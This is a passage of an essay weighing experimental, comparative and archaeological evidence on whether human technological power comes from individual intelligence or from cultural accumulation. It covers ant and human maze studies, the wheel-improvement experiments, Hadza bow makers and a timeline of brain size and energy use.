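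These cases refute the claim that a large effect on the world requires intelligence, but they are much weaker evidence against the claim that intelligence brings control. Cyanobacteria could not have stopped producing oxygen when it began to kill their neighbours. Beavers are good at raising the water level to give their lodges underwater entrances. People dam rivers for irrigation, electricity, drinking water or flood protection, and remove the dams when they change their minds. The beaver's design evolved over millions of years, whereas an engineer can produce a different one within months and can often tell from calculations that it will fail before anyone builds it.

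It is therefore useful to compare species by how many different results an individual can bring about at will within its lifetime. Humans can bring about far more than any other species. Because this flexibility is close to what many people mean by intelligence, researchers would have to measure the two separately, for example by testing intelligence with laboratory puzzles and flexibility by control over food, water or temperature in the field.

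### Ants and people in the same maze

Human technology depends on groups, and how well a species does in groups need not follow from how well its members do alone. In *Comparing cooperative geometric puzzle solving in ants versus humans*, Dreyer, Haluts and colleagues (2025) found a task that both ants and people can do alone or together. The solver has to move a large T-shaped object through three chambers joined by two narrow slits. The object fits through only after an indirect series of turns, and the obvious first move, pushing the long end into the first slit, is wrong.

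The Weizmann Institute's *Ants vs. Humans* (2024) tested how ants and people moved a load through a maze. Longhorn crazy ants, about three millimetres long, worked singly, in groups of about seven and in groups of about 80. They pulled the load because they mistook it for food to carry to their nest. People worked in larger copies of the maze, singly, in groups of six to nine and in groups of 26. Some of the human groups were not allowed to speak or gesture, and wore surgical masks and sunglasses to hide their faces. They could communicate only by pulling on the load, as the ants did, and meters in the handles recorded how hard each person pulled.

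Larger groups of ants did better. Marco Giancotti's blog post on the paper, *My Notes on: When Ants Are Smarter Than People*, reports that very few single ants solved the puzzle, small groups solved it about half the time, and large groups always solved it eventually. People did not improve in the same way in groups. By Giancotti's figures, about 60 percent of individuals solved it in fewer than 13 attempts, compared with about 17 percent of silent groups and 75 percent of groups that could talk. The talking groups were slower, however, because they spent so long in discussion, and according to the research team's own summary, the Weizmann Institute's *Collective problem solving ants vs. humans*, they performed at the level of their average member.

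No single ant understands the maze. In the model that Dreyer and colleagues fitted to the ants' behaviour, a newly arrived ant pulls towards the nest for about ten seconds, then follows the direction the load is already moving. When 80 ants do this, one newcomer can hardly change the direction, so the load keeps sliding along a wall until it eventually reaches an opening. This persistence works as a short-term memory that no individual ant has. Czaczkes (2025), in *Memory encoded in the interactions of ants*, considers this the most exciting part of the study. The silent people also followed whoever pulled first, but this hurt them, because each of them could have worked out a better route alone.

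On average, people did better than ants, and only the best ant groups beat the worst human ones, though some readers concluded that ants are smarter than people in groups. The ants' method also relies on a heavy load and a wall to slide along, and it would be useless for making a tool. Still, the experiment shows that adding people does not automatically multiply ability. In the product form of the relation, $P = G \times C \times N$, power doubles whenever the number of people who cooperate doubles. Here, groups of 26 did little or no better than one person when they could speak, and worse when they could not. But as in Kasparov's game against the World Team, everyone worked on one problem at the same time, and nobody could write anything down, split the task into parts or pass a solution on to the next group.

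### Survival as a measure of success

How long a species lasts is one possible measure of whether its power helps it. Klotz (2026), in *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?*, a preprint from August, argues that nobody has shown that intelligent species last longer. Horseshoe crabs have existed with little change for over 450 million years, about 1,500 times as long as *Homo sapiens*, and cyanobacteria for roughly three billion. After the asteroid impact 66 million years ago, the animals that survived tended to be small, to eat many kinds of food, and to burrow or live in water. Studies of mass extinctions do not list intelligence among the factors that helped species survive.

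Klotz also cites a 2016 study by Gonzalez-Voyer and colleagues, which found that mammals with larger brains face a greater risk of extinction. Large brains take a long time to grow, so these animals have long pregnancies, late weaning and small litters. Birds with larger brains, by contrast, have lower death rates. A trait can therefore help the individual while leaving the species slower to recover from losses. Klotz argues that general intelligence may be the only survival strategy that creates threats to the whole species that uses it, such as nuclear war and engineered pandemics.

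The comparison of lifespans is uneven because horseshoe crabs and cyanobacteria are lineages in which many species have come and gone, while *Homo sapiens* is one species. It would be fairer to compare those lineages with the primates, which go back more than 55 million years, or to compare *Homo sapiens* with a single species of horseshoe crab. Klotz admits that the comparison is also biased because we see only the simple lineages that survived, not the many that died out. The mass extinctions are no test of general intelligence either, since no species alive at the time had much of it. Klotz grants that a sufficiently advanced species might deflect an asteroid, but calls this speculative.

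The argument about self-made threats is stronger, though it is doubtful that humans are the only species to create them. Some geologists think that oxygen from cyanobacteria destroyed much of the methane that kept the early Earth warm, causing a global ice age that would have endangered the cyanobacteria too. More importantly, survival is different from technological power, since a horseshoe crab can outlast us without controlling anything. Klotz's paradox also assumes that intelligence, at least in humans, leads to a great deal of power, because intelligence could only endanger a species through nuclear weapons if it had helped that species build them.

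A commenter on *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals* gives the best reply to the remaining objection, about the sample of one. The commenter argues that only one living species has passed the threshold beyond which knowledge accumulates. Below that threshold, claws, speed and body weight matter more than intelligence, so we shouldn't expect chimpanzees to control leopards. Another commenter places the threshold at the ability to make better weapons than other animals are born with. The threshold would then depend on the competition and the materials within reach, and a species in the sea might never reach it, however intelligent it became.

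The idea that intelligence brings power only above a threshold fits the evidence from nonhuman primates, in which tool use rises with other signs of intelligence but control over other species does not appear. But it preserves the link between intelligence and power by giving up the general rule that more intelligent species have more power. If only one living species is above the threshold, comparing living species cannot show where the threshold lies, which of the many differences between humans and apes took us past it, or whether more intelligence beyond it brings more power. The most useful comparisons would be with Neanderthals and other extinct relatives, who had hands, made stone tools and used fire.

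## Experiments on how technology improves

Humans both reason about objects and learn from one another, so comparisons with other species cannot easily show which ability gives humans better tools. Experimenters can partly separate the two by asking a series of people to improve the same object, controlling what each person learns from the one before, and measuring how well the object works and how well its makers understand it.

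Researchers usually present this work as a contest between two hypotheses. According to the cognitive niche hypothesis, people invent and refine tools within their own lifetimes by working out what causes what. According to the cultural niche hypothesis, tools improve because each generation keeps the versions that work, whether or not anyone knows why. Boyd, Richerson and Henrich defend the cultural view in *The cultural evolution of technology*. They point out that until recently, human artefacts were not obviously more complex than those made by animals with limited cognition that do not learn from one another. They think the advantage of cultural evolution is that it produces useful tools much faster than genetic evolution does.

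### The wheel experiment

In 2019 Maxime Derex, who studies cultural evolution, and three colleagues tested the cultural hypothesis with a wheel that rolls down a sloping track about a metre long. Each of its four spokes carries a weight of about 100 grams that can sit at any of 12 positions, so there are $12^4$ = 20,736 possible arrangements. The task is to position the weights so that the wheel descends as fast as possible.

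Two properties determine the wheel's speed. One is its moment of inertia, which measures how hard it is to make the wheel spin faster. A weight of mass $m$ at a distance $r$ from the axle contributes $mr^2$. The innermost position is 6.5 centimetres from the centre and the outermost about 37, so moving all four weights from the inside to the outside increases their contribution more than 30-fold. The other property is the position of the centre of mass, the point where the wheel would balance. The wheel starts faster if this point is initially above the axle and towards the downhill side. Moving a weight outwards can improve the start, but it also raises the moment of inertia.

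Students in Lille took part one at a time. Each chose positions for the four weights on a computer, an experimenter set the weights, and the computer timed the wheel's descent. After five tries, the student predicted which wheel would be faster in each of ten pairs. The next student saw the last two arrangements and their speeds, then had five tries. Derex and his colleagues ran 14 chains of five students and paid each student according to the speed of their own wheels and the next student's.

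The average speed on the last try rose from 123.6 metres an hour in the first generation to 145.7 in the fifth, which cut the descent from about 29 seconds to 25. The fastest possible wheel would have reached about 154 metres an hour. Scores on the prediction test hardly changed, from 4.60 out of 10 in the first generation to 4.47 in the fifth. Each question offered three answers ("wheel 1", "wheel 2" and "no difference"), so guessing every answer would score 3.3 on average. If students knew some answers and guessed evenly on the rest, a score of 4.6 means they knew about two of the answers.

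Students in another 14 chains also wrote down a theory of what makes the wheel fast and passed it on. Their wheels improved at about the same rate. Of the 56 students who inherited a theory, only six received one that covered both properties, and 18 received an irrelevant one. Students who inherited a theory about either inertia or the centre of mass did better on questions about that property and worse on questions about the other. One likely reason is that a theory narrowed what students tried, so they had less chance to notice anything else.

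However, the students tended to put the centre of mass at the axle or in the upper, downhill part of the wheel, where it helps, so they were not choosing at random. The experiment shows that a device can improve along a chain while people get no better at answering questions about it, but it does not rule out that the students contributed more than copying.

### The case for technical reasoning

In *The elephant in the room*, Osiurak and Reynaud take the opposite view, that cumulative technology depends mainly on technical reasoning, a non-social skill. They were working on this argument when the Lille result appeared. Osiurak recalls in a blog post, *Technical reasoning is important to avoid reinventing the wheel*, that he and his colleagues noticed a possible flaw in the prediction test. One of the three answers, "no difference", was never correct. Students who expected each answer to be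 correct equally often would have chosen it about a third of the time and been wrong each time they did.

In *Technical reasoning is important for cumulative technological culture*, Osiurak, Lasserre and colleagues (2021) rebuilt the wheel and used two longer tests of understanding, each with 24 four-choice questions. The wheels again got faster over the generations, but this time the participants' understanding also improved.

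The "no difference" option probably explains only part of the disagreement. If students chose it on a third of the questions regardless of what they knew, it would have shrunk any rise in their scores by only a third. A third team, Högberg, Lombard and colleagues (2024), also tried the original ten pairs without that option. In *Human socio-technical evolution through the lens of an abstracted-wheel experiment*, they tested 90 people in Gothenburg and found only a slight rise in scores. The longer tests may have mattered more, since ten questions give a noisy measure of what somebody knows.

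Högberg and colleagues also graded the participants' written theories from 0 to 4. The grades rose by about 0.4 per generation over the first four generations, and people with better theories tended to make faster wheels. Scores on the prediction test were unrelated to theory grades or wheel speed. Högberg and colleagues conclude that the test was flawed, because participants practised building wheels but were tested on comparing pictures of them. However, some of the rise in theory grades could come from copying good sentences, because everyone after the first generation read the previous person's theory before writing their own.

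Two further experiments support a role for reasoning. In *Technical reasoning bolsters cumulative technological culture through convergent transformations* (2022), Osiurak's group reported that a physical system still improved when participants received only partial or degraded information from their predecessors. Participants' understanding also rose, and their solutions became more alike over the generations. Blindly copying degraded information should pass on its flaws, so participants were probably reconstructing what was missing. In *Cognitive requirements of cumulative culture* (2015), Zwirner and Thornton had people build baskets. Even those who worked alone refined their designs over several attempts, which Zwirner and Thornton attribute partly to reasoning about causes. Teaching helped but was not essential.

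A brain-imaging study from 2025 suggests that learning from others and reasoning about objects overlap. According to *The technical-reasoning network is recruited when people observe others make or teach*, brain areas associated with technical reasoning are active when people watch somebody make a tool or teach how to make one. Some of what looks like copying may therefore involve working out what the other person is doing to the material. But activity in these areas does not show that copying requires such reasoning.

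### Taking understanding out of the task

In all of these wheel studies, people who understand more may make better wheels, but they may also understand more because they inherited better wheels. *The roles of cultural transmission and causal reasoning in the cultural evolution*, by Saral, Ibáñez de Aldecoa and Derex, gets around this problem by changing how much there is to understand. It reports two experiments with 450 people each, again in chains of five, using three versions of the task.

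Some chains adjusted a digital wheel and watched it roll. Others moved four sliders and never heard about a wheel, although their payoffs followed the same physics. For the remaining chains, the researchers shuffled the payoffs among the arrangements, so that the result of one arrangement gave no clue about any other. The second experiment used unequal weights and rewarded the slowest wheel that still reached the bottom. Payoffs rose in every version:

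| Version of the task | Gain per generation, first experiment (pence) | Gain per generation, second experiment (pence) |
|---|---|---|
| Visible wheel | 1.23 | 0.74 |
| Sliders, payoffs follow the physics | 1.61 | 1.01 |
| Sliders, shuffled payoffs | 1.29 | 0.97 |

People can improve their results even when there is nothing to understand. Suppose payoffs are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The best of $n$ random tries is then $n/(n+1)$ on average. One person with five tries can expect a best result of 0.83, and a chain of five people with five tries each can expect 0.96 if it never loses its best result. Improvement over the generations is therefore not in itself evidence of understanding, since it can come from just keeping what works.

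Understanding seems to have helped early on. People whose sliders followed the physics earned about 11 pence more on average than people with shuffled payoffs in the first experiment, and about 4 pence more in the second. Part of the larger gap arose because beginners like to set all the sliders to the same position, and with equal weights a wheel set that way always rolls. The second experiment removed this advantage, and the remaining benefit arose mostly in the first three generations. Seeing the wheel made no measurable difference in either experiment, which counts somewhat against the view that people rely on a special ability to reason about physical objects.

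Even the smaller gap may not be due to reasoning. When payoffs follow the physics, similar arrangements tend to earn similar amounts, so someone can do well without any theory by making small changes to the best arrangement so far. This habit is useless when payoffs are shuffled. By shuffling them, Saral and colleagues removed everything that reasoning could exploit, but also what unthinking trial and error could.

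### Whether the wheel could have shown a benefit

Derex and his colleagues regard the wheel as a conservative test. It has only two relevant properties, whereas a bow has many, so people who cannot understand the wheel are unlikely to understand a bow. This is a good argument about how much people understand, but a weaker one about whether understanding helps, because a simple task is also easier to do without understanding it.

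The Lille students had little left to gain from a good theory, because the first generation had already reached 80 percent of the maximum speed by their last try. Feedback was immediate and exact, and a bad wheel cost a student at most about three euros. Toolmakers often have none of these advantages. They may need a season to find out whether a boat leaks or a bow breaks, and chance affects the result of every hunt. The number of possible designs also grows quickly with the number of parts. With ten adjustable parts instead of four, each with 12 positions, there would be about 62 billion arrangements. Random tries would rarely find a good one, though so many parts would also be harder to reason about.

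The task also never changed. *Shared intentionality, reason-giving and the evolution of human culture* argues that understanding matters most when the usual materials run out or an old tool has to do a new job. Someone who knows only the steps cannot tell which to change. Researchers could test this by making the track steeper or one weight heavier halfway along a chain, then comparing people who had inherited a correct theory with people who had inherited only good arrangements. If the group with the theory recovered no faster, that would be much stronger evidence against the importance of understanding than the original result.

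### What Hadza bow makers know

Bows are a more realistic case. Many of the Hadza people of northern Tanzania still hunt and gather. More than 95 percent of Hadza men own a bow, and boys start making their own at about three. ASU News' *Researchers take aim at the evolution of traditional technologies* (2021) reports that Jacob Harris and Brian Wood interviewed 64 skilled bow makers aged 15 to 77 in five camps. They asked how small changes to a bow would affect the arrow's speed or the noise of the shot, and compared the answers with engineering research.

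One question was about draw weight, the force needed to pull the string back. A bow with a higher draw weight stores more energy and shoots a faster arrow. Another was about brace height, the distance from the string to the inside of the bow. Raising it shortens the distance over which the string pushes the arrow, so the arrow leaves more slowly.

The bow makers understood some of these trade-offs but not others, and some of their design choices seemed to follow custom rather than performance. Older men did not know more than younger ones, and no one knew much more than the rest. Robert Boyd, who worked on both this study and the wheel experiment, takes the result as evidence that complex technology can evolve with only partial understanding. Harris is more cautious, saying that the two hypotheses can both be true because some parts of the technology were more closely tied to causal knowledge.

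The interviews are better evidence about how people keep a technology than about how they invent it. A Hadza boy can copy a good bow from his father, but someone who had never seen a bow would need other abilities to make one. The original inventors may have understood more than their descendants do, or less. Questions about hypothetical changes may also miss practical skill, a criticism Högberg and his team make of the wheel test. A craftsman might feel that a bow is wrong and correct it without being able to say beforehand what the change would do. Still, these men have made bows since childhood and depend on them for most of their meat. If even they understand only part of how a bow works, people evidently don't need full understanding to keep making good ones.

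### How many people to learn from

Larger groups of people who share ideas could make better technology even if none of their members reasons any better. Suppose the quality of people's attempts at making something follows a bell curve, and everyone can copy the best attempt. On average, the best of two attempts is 0.56 standard deviations above the mean, the best of four is 1.03, the best of eight is 1.42 and the best of sixteen is 1.77. Each doubling of the group adds less than the one before.

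In 2013 Derex and another group of colleagues published a test of this idea with 366 men, who played a computer game in groups of 2, 4, 8 or 16. The players first watched demonstrations of how to make a simple arrowhead and a more complicated fishing net. In each of 15 rounds they chose one to make and could learn from what others in their group had made. Larger groups improved their products more often and lost less of what they had learned from the demonstrations. They were also more likely to keep both skills, while small groups often lost one, as Joseph Henrich's population model predicts.

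A group of 16 makes 240 attempts in 15 rounds and a pair makes 30, so some of the larger group's advantage comes from having more attempts to choose from. This is the theory's proposed mechanism, and it requires only that people can recognise and copy a good result. But the players had seen at the start how to make both objects, so the game mainly tested whether groups could keep and refine a skill, rather than whether they could build up a technology that no member could have produced alone.

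Michael Muthukrishna and his colleagues (2014) varied the number of people each learner could learn from. In one experiment, ten successive generations of participants had to reproduce a complicated picture with unfamiliar software. Performance improved steadily across generations when participants received information from five members of the previous generation, but not when they received it from only one. Another experiment began with people trained to tie a set of climbing knots. Skill declined in both conditions, but faster when each learner had a single teacher. By the last generation of each experiment, everyone with five teachers did better than everyone with one.

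These learners had five sets of instructions as well as a choice of whom to copy, so the results do not show which of the two helped. Having more teachers can also hinder improvement. In 2019 Nicolas Fay and his colleagues asked 543 people to make paper planes after seeing planes by one, two or four predecessors. Flight distances improved over the generations only when people saw a single predecessor's planes, and the improvement was about the same as when individuals practised alone. People who saw more planes had better ones to copy, but they may have had trouble remembering which was best and how its maker had folded it.

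*Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs in the experimental study*, a 2024 review, concludes that cumulative culture is more likely in larger or partly connected groups. Partial connection can help because people who all see the same early success tend to copy it and stop looking for alternatives. The paper plane results suggest that learners must also be able to tell which version is best and learn how to make it. The groups that moved the T-shaped load and the World Team that played Kasparov had a different problem, which was agreeing on a single action. Larger numbers help more when people can each try something and copy the best result, because they don't need to agree.

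### One puzzle box for three species

Lewis Dean and his colleagues (2012) gave the same kind of puzzle box to groups of capuchins, chimpanzees, and three- and four-year-old children. The box had three stages, each building on the one before and giving a better reward. Sliding a door earned the first reward. To get the second, a player had to press a button so that the door would slide further, and to get the third, they also had to turn a dial.

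After about 30 hours with the box, only one of 33 chimpanzees had reached the third stage. No capuchin reached it in 53 hours. In five of the eight groups of children, at least two children reached it within two and a half hours. The children told one another what to do, copied one another's actions and gave away some of the stickers they won. Children who received more of this help got further. Dean and his colleagues saw no teaching or giving among the chimpanzees and capuchins, which treated the box mainly as a way to get food for themselves.

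This result fits the Leipzig test battery, in which the children's largest lead was in social learning. It also supports the view that humans build on one another's discoveries because they cooperate. But the link between help and success is only a correlation, and children may have been more willing to help those who were already doing well. The children could also talk, and they came from nurseries where adults explain things and hand out toys with doors and buttons. The animals may also have had little reason to look for a second reward if the first one satisfied them.

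### What young children invent on their own

Young children seem to be poor inventors, which one might not expect if technology depended mainly on individual reasoning. In 2011 Sarah Beck and her colleagues asked children to lift a small bucket out of a tall tube. Most children could choose a hook when one was available, but when they had only a straight pipe cleaner, those aged three to five almost never thought of bending it. Once an adult showed them how to make a hook, even the youngest found it easy. Mark Nielsen and others later found that Bushman children in southern Africa also rarely invented the hook.

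Children do much better when they only need to use a tool that is already there. In *A cross-cultural investigation of young children's spontaneous invention of tool use behaviours*, Neldner, Reindl and colleagues (2020) tested 74 Bushman children in South Africa and 77 children in Brisbane, all aged two to five. The 12 tasks were modelled on how wild apes find food, such as dipping a stick into a tube. The experimenter provided a suitable tool for each task but did not demonstrate its use. For every task, some children in both places found the technique that apes use. The Australian children used the tool correctly 83 percent of the time and the Bushman children 53 percent.

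Neldner and colleagues do not attribute this difference to ability. The boxes contained materials such as Plasticine and polystyrene, which were much more familiar to the Australian children, and some of the Bushman children may not have eaten breakfast. The gap shows how much children can gain from already knowing what their culture's materials do, even when nobody demonstrates anything.

Both groups also did better on the techniques that are more common among wild apes. This suggests that the same techniques are hard for apes and children, and that the two may share much of the ability needed to discover simple tool use. Children this age have a clearer advantage over apes in learning from others how to make a tool. Adults are much better than five-year-olds at inventing tools, but they have had much longer to learn from other people.

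### Skills that chimpanzees and bumblebees did not find alone

Until recently, many researchers thought that only humans could learn a skill from others that was too hard for them to discover alone. Two studies published in 2024 challenge this. In one, at a sanctuary in Zambia, Edwin van Leeuwen and his colleagues gave 66 chimpanzees a box that released peanuts. To get them, a chimpanzee had to fetch a wooden ball, pull out a drawer and hold it open, put the ball in, and push the drawer shut. None of them worked this out in three months. The researchers then trained one chimpanzee in each of the two groups. Over the next three months, 14 of the others learned the skill.

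Alice Bridges, Lars Chittka and their colleagues built a smaller box for bumblebees. A bee had to push a blue tab out of the way before it could push a red tab and reach sugar water. Bees without a demonstrator never opened the box, although some colonies had up to 24 days. To train the demonstrators, the researchers had to add an extra reward at the first step, because the bees otherwise gave up on it. When 15 untrained bees each foraged with a trained partner, five learned the whole sequence without receiving the extra reward.

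A bee's brain has about a million neurons, compared with a human's 86 billion, so copying a skill that one could not invent does not require much general intelligence. But humans invented the skills in both studies. If no animal in a population can discover a skill, none can learn it by copying another. The studies are therefore good evidence about learning but weaker evidence that animals build up such skills in nature. Neither species improved the technique after learning it. *The refinement paradox and cumulative cultural evolution*, also from 2024, describes the evidence for cumulative culture in animals as "limited, circumstantial and contested".

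It also offers a reason why accumulation might be rare, based on a tournament between computer strategies for learning. Strategies that spent time refining behaviour generally did badly where little refinement had taken place, and did well only if they chose carefully when to refine. When a society's technology is already highly refined, one person can rarely improve on it, so copying without question may work better. This could help explain why people in rich societies copy so readily, although it assumes that somebody has already done the refining.

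Thomas Morgan and Marcus Feldman (2024) draw a different conclusion from the animal evidence. They accept that other species can accumulate culture and pass it on accurately, and propose that human culture is distinctive because it is open-ended, meaning it can keep producing new possibilities without limit. They compare it with other kinds of inheritance, such as the piece of her mother's fungus that a young leafcutter ant queen takes with her to start a new garden. Ants have passed on such fungus for millions of years, and although it has changed, its use is still to feed ants, whereas people can combine ideas from unrelated fields and carry out long plans in which each step has steps of its own.

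The proposal describes the gap in technological power better than a simple division between species with and without cumulative culture. But it is hard to test, because nobody can watch a culture long enough to know that it will never run out of new possibilities. It also does not settle what makes human culture open-ended. The ability to keep a complicated plan in mind could be part of general intelligence, depend on language, or be a skill people learn from their culture.

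### What every participant brings

No experiment with human participants can remove intelligence from the process. Even with shuffled payoffs, people had to follow instructions, compare scores to see which arrangement had done better, and decide whether to keep it. The experiment shows that people can improve something without understanding how it works, but not that they can do so without intelligence. Chimpanzees would have to learn the task before anyone could compare them with people on it.

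Copying also draws on general ability, so it is hard to treat the two as competing explanations. Baimel, Juda and colleagues (2021), in *Machiavellian strategist or cultural learner*, taught 280 children aged about three to seven a game of dividing stickers. The adults who demonstrated it also did useless things, such as tapping each sticker twice. Among the 118 children who took tests of general cognitive ability, those with higher scores copied more of these useless actions. Such tests may partly measure the ability to notice and remember what other people do.

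Participants also bring their culture with them. The wheel was unfamiliar to the students in Lille, Lyon and Gothenburg, but they had all learned some physics at school, could read, and had handled wheels and weights since childhood. Högberg and colleagues add that the participants never touched the wheel and didn't need it outside the experiment. Some were surprised to learn there was a real wheel in the room. A chain of five university students, each spending about half an hour at a screen, differs in all these ways from a community that hunts with the bows it makes.

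Most of these studies do not compare people of different ability, so they provide little direct evidence about whether technological power tracks general intelligence. An exception is a 2019 experiment by De Oliveira, Reynaud and Osiurak, in which chains of people built towers as high as they could. The researchers also tested each person's technical reasoning, fluid intelligence, creativity and understanding of other minds. Technical reasoning best predicted a tower's height. This suggests that a specific ability may matter more than general intelligence for some technologies, although building a tower is close to what a test of technical reasoning measures. Nobody seems to have compared long chains of people with high general ability to long chains of people with low general ability, starting both from the same design.

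Finally, most of these tasks fix the range of possible designs in advance. A participant can find a better position for a weight on the wheel, for example, but cannot add a fifth spoke, oil the axle or use a sledge instead. Such experiments can measure how people refine a design, but not how they invent a new kind of object.

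## The archaeological and historical record

The experiments with wheels and puzzle boxes were too short for brains to evolve. Archaeology covers more than three million years, during which brains tripled in size and tools advanced from sharp stones to satellites. The dates can show whether technology advanced soon after brains did, as the ability view predicts, or only after a long delay.

### Brains and tools on one timeline

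The brain sizes below are rough averages. The energy figures, which include food, are estimates that Earl Cook published in 1971, converted to watts.

| Time | Brain size (cm³) | Technology | Energy use per person (watts) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.3 million years ago | 450 | Oldest known stone tools, in Kenya | 100 |
| 1.8 million years ago | 600–900 | First hand axes | |
| 400,000 years ago | 1,200 | Regular use of fire, wooden spears | |
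| 300,000 years ago | 1,400 | Earliest known *Homo sapiens*, flakes struck from prepared stones | |
| 100,000 years ago | 1,400 | Hunting with stone-tipped spears | 240 |
| 11,500 years ago | 1,400 | Farming begins | |
| 7,000 years ago | 1,400 | Farming villages | 580 |
| 5,300 years ago | 1,350 | Writing | |
| 1400 | 1,350 | Ploughs and watermills in north-western Europe | 1,260 |
| 1875 | 1,350 | Steam power in England | 3,700 |
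| 1970 | 1,350 | Cars and electricity in the United States | 11,100 |

The energy figures are uncertain, and the later ones describe the countries that used the most energy. The historian Tony Wrigley's figures for England and Wales in the 1560s imply about 640 watts per person, half Cook's figure for the same part of Europe in 1400. There is also no good measure of technology as a whole. *Complexity and technological evolution* finds no dataset good enough to test the common belief that technology grows more complex over time.

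But the order of events is fairly clear. People began farming only in about the last 4 percent of the time since the earliest known *Homo sapiens*. If five million people lived just before farming, each using 240 watts, humanity used about as much power as one large power station produces. It now uses about 16,000 times as much, though human brains are no larger. This is the main evidence that something other than brain growth caused most of the increase in power.

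The earlier part of the timeline fits the ability view better. In 2024 Jonathan Paige and Charles Perreault counted the distinct steps needed to make stone tools at sites up to 3.3 million years old. Before 1.8 million years ago, toolmakers used two to four steps. They used four to seven until about 600,000 years ago, and up to 18 after that. Brains grew over the same period, and quickly towards its end. But the trend does not show which caused the other, because better tools and cooked food could also have made it easier to feed a large brain. Simple tools also did not require a large brain. *Homo floresiensis*, a small human relative that lived in Indonesia until about 50,000 years ago, had a brain of roughly 400 cubic centimetres but made stone flakes.

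Technology and brain size rose together for more than two million years, then technology kept advancing after brain size stopped rising. The threshold view predicts this pattern. It also fits the product form, $P = G \times C \times N$, with knowledge and population growing while ability stays the same. It does not fit a steady correlation between ability and power, unless ability kept rising in ways that brain size doesn't reflect.

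### Whether innate ability stayed constant

Brains can change shape without growing. In 2018 Simon Neubauer, Jean-Jacques Hublin and Philipp Gunz compared the inner surfaces of 20 *Homo sapiens* skulls, from 300,000 to 10,000 years old, with those of living people. Even the oldest brains were about as large as ours, but they were longer and flatter. The rounder modern shape developed gradually and was complete only between about 100,000 and 35,000 years ago. Neubauer and his colleagues noted that signs of modern behaviour, such as ornaments and more varied tools, accumulate in the archaeological record over the same period.

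If the change in skull shape brought an important change in ability, people may have had fully modern minds for a third of our species' history or less. That would shorten the delay before farming from nearly 290,000 years to between 24,000 and 90,000, which is still very long. But skull shape may not reveal anything about thinking. In 2022 Christoph Zollikofer and his colleagues found that children's skulls from Ethiopia, dating from about 160,000 years ago, already had a modern shape, although the adults' skulls did not. They suggested that faces had changed rather than brains.

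The best evidence that the capacity for modern technology is old comes from living people. The ancestors of some southern African hunter-gatherers separated from those of most other people well over 100,000 years ago, though the groups later mixed somewhat. Children from all these populations can learn to read, program computers or repair engines. The simplest explanation is that their common ancestors already had that potential. However, learning a technique is easier than inventing it, so this does not prove that the rate of invention stayed the same.

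Some researchers think that brains have even shrunk. In 2021 Jeremy DeSilva and his colleagues dated a decrease to about 3,000 years ago, and suggested that people needed less brain tissue once they could rely on knowledge stored in their society. Brian Villmoare and Mark Grabowski reanalysed the data in 2022 and found no decrease. More than half of the nearly 1,000 skulls came from the last century, and very few from the period of the proposed decrease. If brains did shrink, they did so while technology was advancing quickly, though they should have grown if technological power simply tracked brain size.

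Ancient DNA provides some evidence of recent change in the other direction. In a 2024 preprint, Ali Akbari, David Reich and their colleagues analysed DNA from more than 8,000 people who lived in western Eurasia over the past 14,000 years. They found that natural selection had favoured combinations of genetic variants that are now associated with more schooling, higher household income and better scores on intelligence tests. They warned that because these traits are measured in modern industrial societies, it is unclear what the variants did for people in the past. A variant now associated with more schooling might have spread because it affected health or the age at which people had children.

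The trend has sometimes been downward. In 2017 Augustine Kong and his colleagues reported that genetic variants associated with more schooling had become slightly rarer among Icelanders born between 1910 and 1990. Over the same period Iceland went from an economy based on fishing and sheep farming to a modern industrial one.

Innate ability therefore probably changed somewhat, but such changes don't explain the timing of the great advances well. People started farming independently in the Middle East, China, New Guinea and the Americas within a few thousand years of one another, after tens of thousands of years in which nobody had. For genes to explain this, they would have had to change in the same way in all these places at nearly the same time. The end of the last ice age, however, affected all of them. Peter Richerson, Robert Boyd and Robert Bettinger argue that farming was nearly impossible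 before then, because the climate was dry and changed too abruptly, and the air held too little carbon dioxide for crops to grow well.

### Neanderthals and the disappearance of large animals

Neanderthals had brains as large as ours. They controlled fire, glued stone points to wooden shafts with birch tar and hunted large animals, but in some 300,000 years they never developed anything like farming. If brain size were enough, they should have been as likely to develop it as our own ancestors. For a long time their technology was about as advanced as our ancestors'. Around 100,000 years ago, Neanderthals and *Homo sapiens* in what is now Israel made very similar stone tools.

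By the time Neanderthals disappeared, about 40,000 years ago, their culture was clearly simpler than that of modern humans. *On the antiquity of language* attributes this mainly to their small numbers, citing an estimate that they had about a tenth of the population of the modern humans who replaced them in Europe. They were also thinly spread, and local groups repeatedly died out, taking their knowledge with them. This could explain the cultural difference without a difference in intelligence, but low numbers could also result from worse technology, since people who get less food from the same land leave fewer descendants. Neanderthals also lacked the rounder brain that Neubauer and his colleagues describe, so comparing them with modern humans controls for brain size but not for ability.

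Many archaeologists have also attributed the burst of new tools and ornaments among *Homo sapiens* to growing populations. *The empirical case against the ‘demographic turn’ in Palaeolithic archaeology* (Collard, Vaesen et al., 2016) disputes such explanations. One difficulty is the timing. *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity* (Vaesen, Collard et al., 2016) reports that some genetic estimates indicate the African population was shrinking between 90,000 and 75,000 years ago, when the new behaviour appeared there. Europe's population was also at a low point when the behaviour appeared there. Neither brain size nor population gives a simple explanation of this period.

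People were already powerful in at least one respect, their effect on other large animals. According to Anthony Barnosky's figures, Africa lost about 18 percent of its genera of mammals weighing over 44 kilograms in the past 50,000 years or so, Eurasia 36 percent, North America 72 percent, South America 83 percent and Australia 88 percent. The losses were worst where the animals had evolved without humans. Most of Australia's large mammals died out within several thousand years of people's arrival, long before those in the Americas, so a single worldwide change in climate cannot explain both. Climate may still have contributed, especially in North America, where people arrived as the ice age was ending.

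A little extra hunting is enough to wipe out a species that breeds slowly. If hunters kill slightly more animals than are born, so that a population shrinks by 1 percent a year, it will fall to a thousandth of its size in about 690 years, too slowly for any hunter to notice much in a lifetime.

Even so, the extinctions show that humans had become dangerous to almost every other large animal, including mammoths and giant ground sloths, while using little energy beyond food and fire. People were therefore more powerful than chimpanzees before farming or industry. Such power may go back even further. In 2020 Søren Faurby and his colleagues found that large carnivores in East Africa had declined over the past four million years, and that brain growth in human ancestors predicted this decline better than rainfall or vegetation did. This directly supports the idea that technological power tracks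 general intelligence, although any two things that change steadily over four million years will correlate, whether or not one causes the other.

### How Tasmania could lose its tools

Rising seas cut Tasmania off from Australia between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. When Europeans began arriving, Tasmanians had only about 24 kinds of tool. Aboriginal Australians on the mainland had nearly all of these and hundreds more, including nets, boomerangs and spear-throwers. At Rocky Cape in Tasmania, archaeologists found three stone tools for every bone tool from 7,000 years ago, 15 for every one from 4,000 years ago, and no bone tools from the last 3,500 years.

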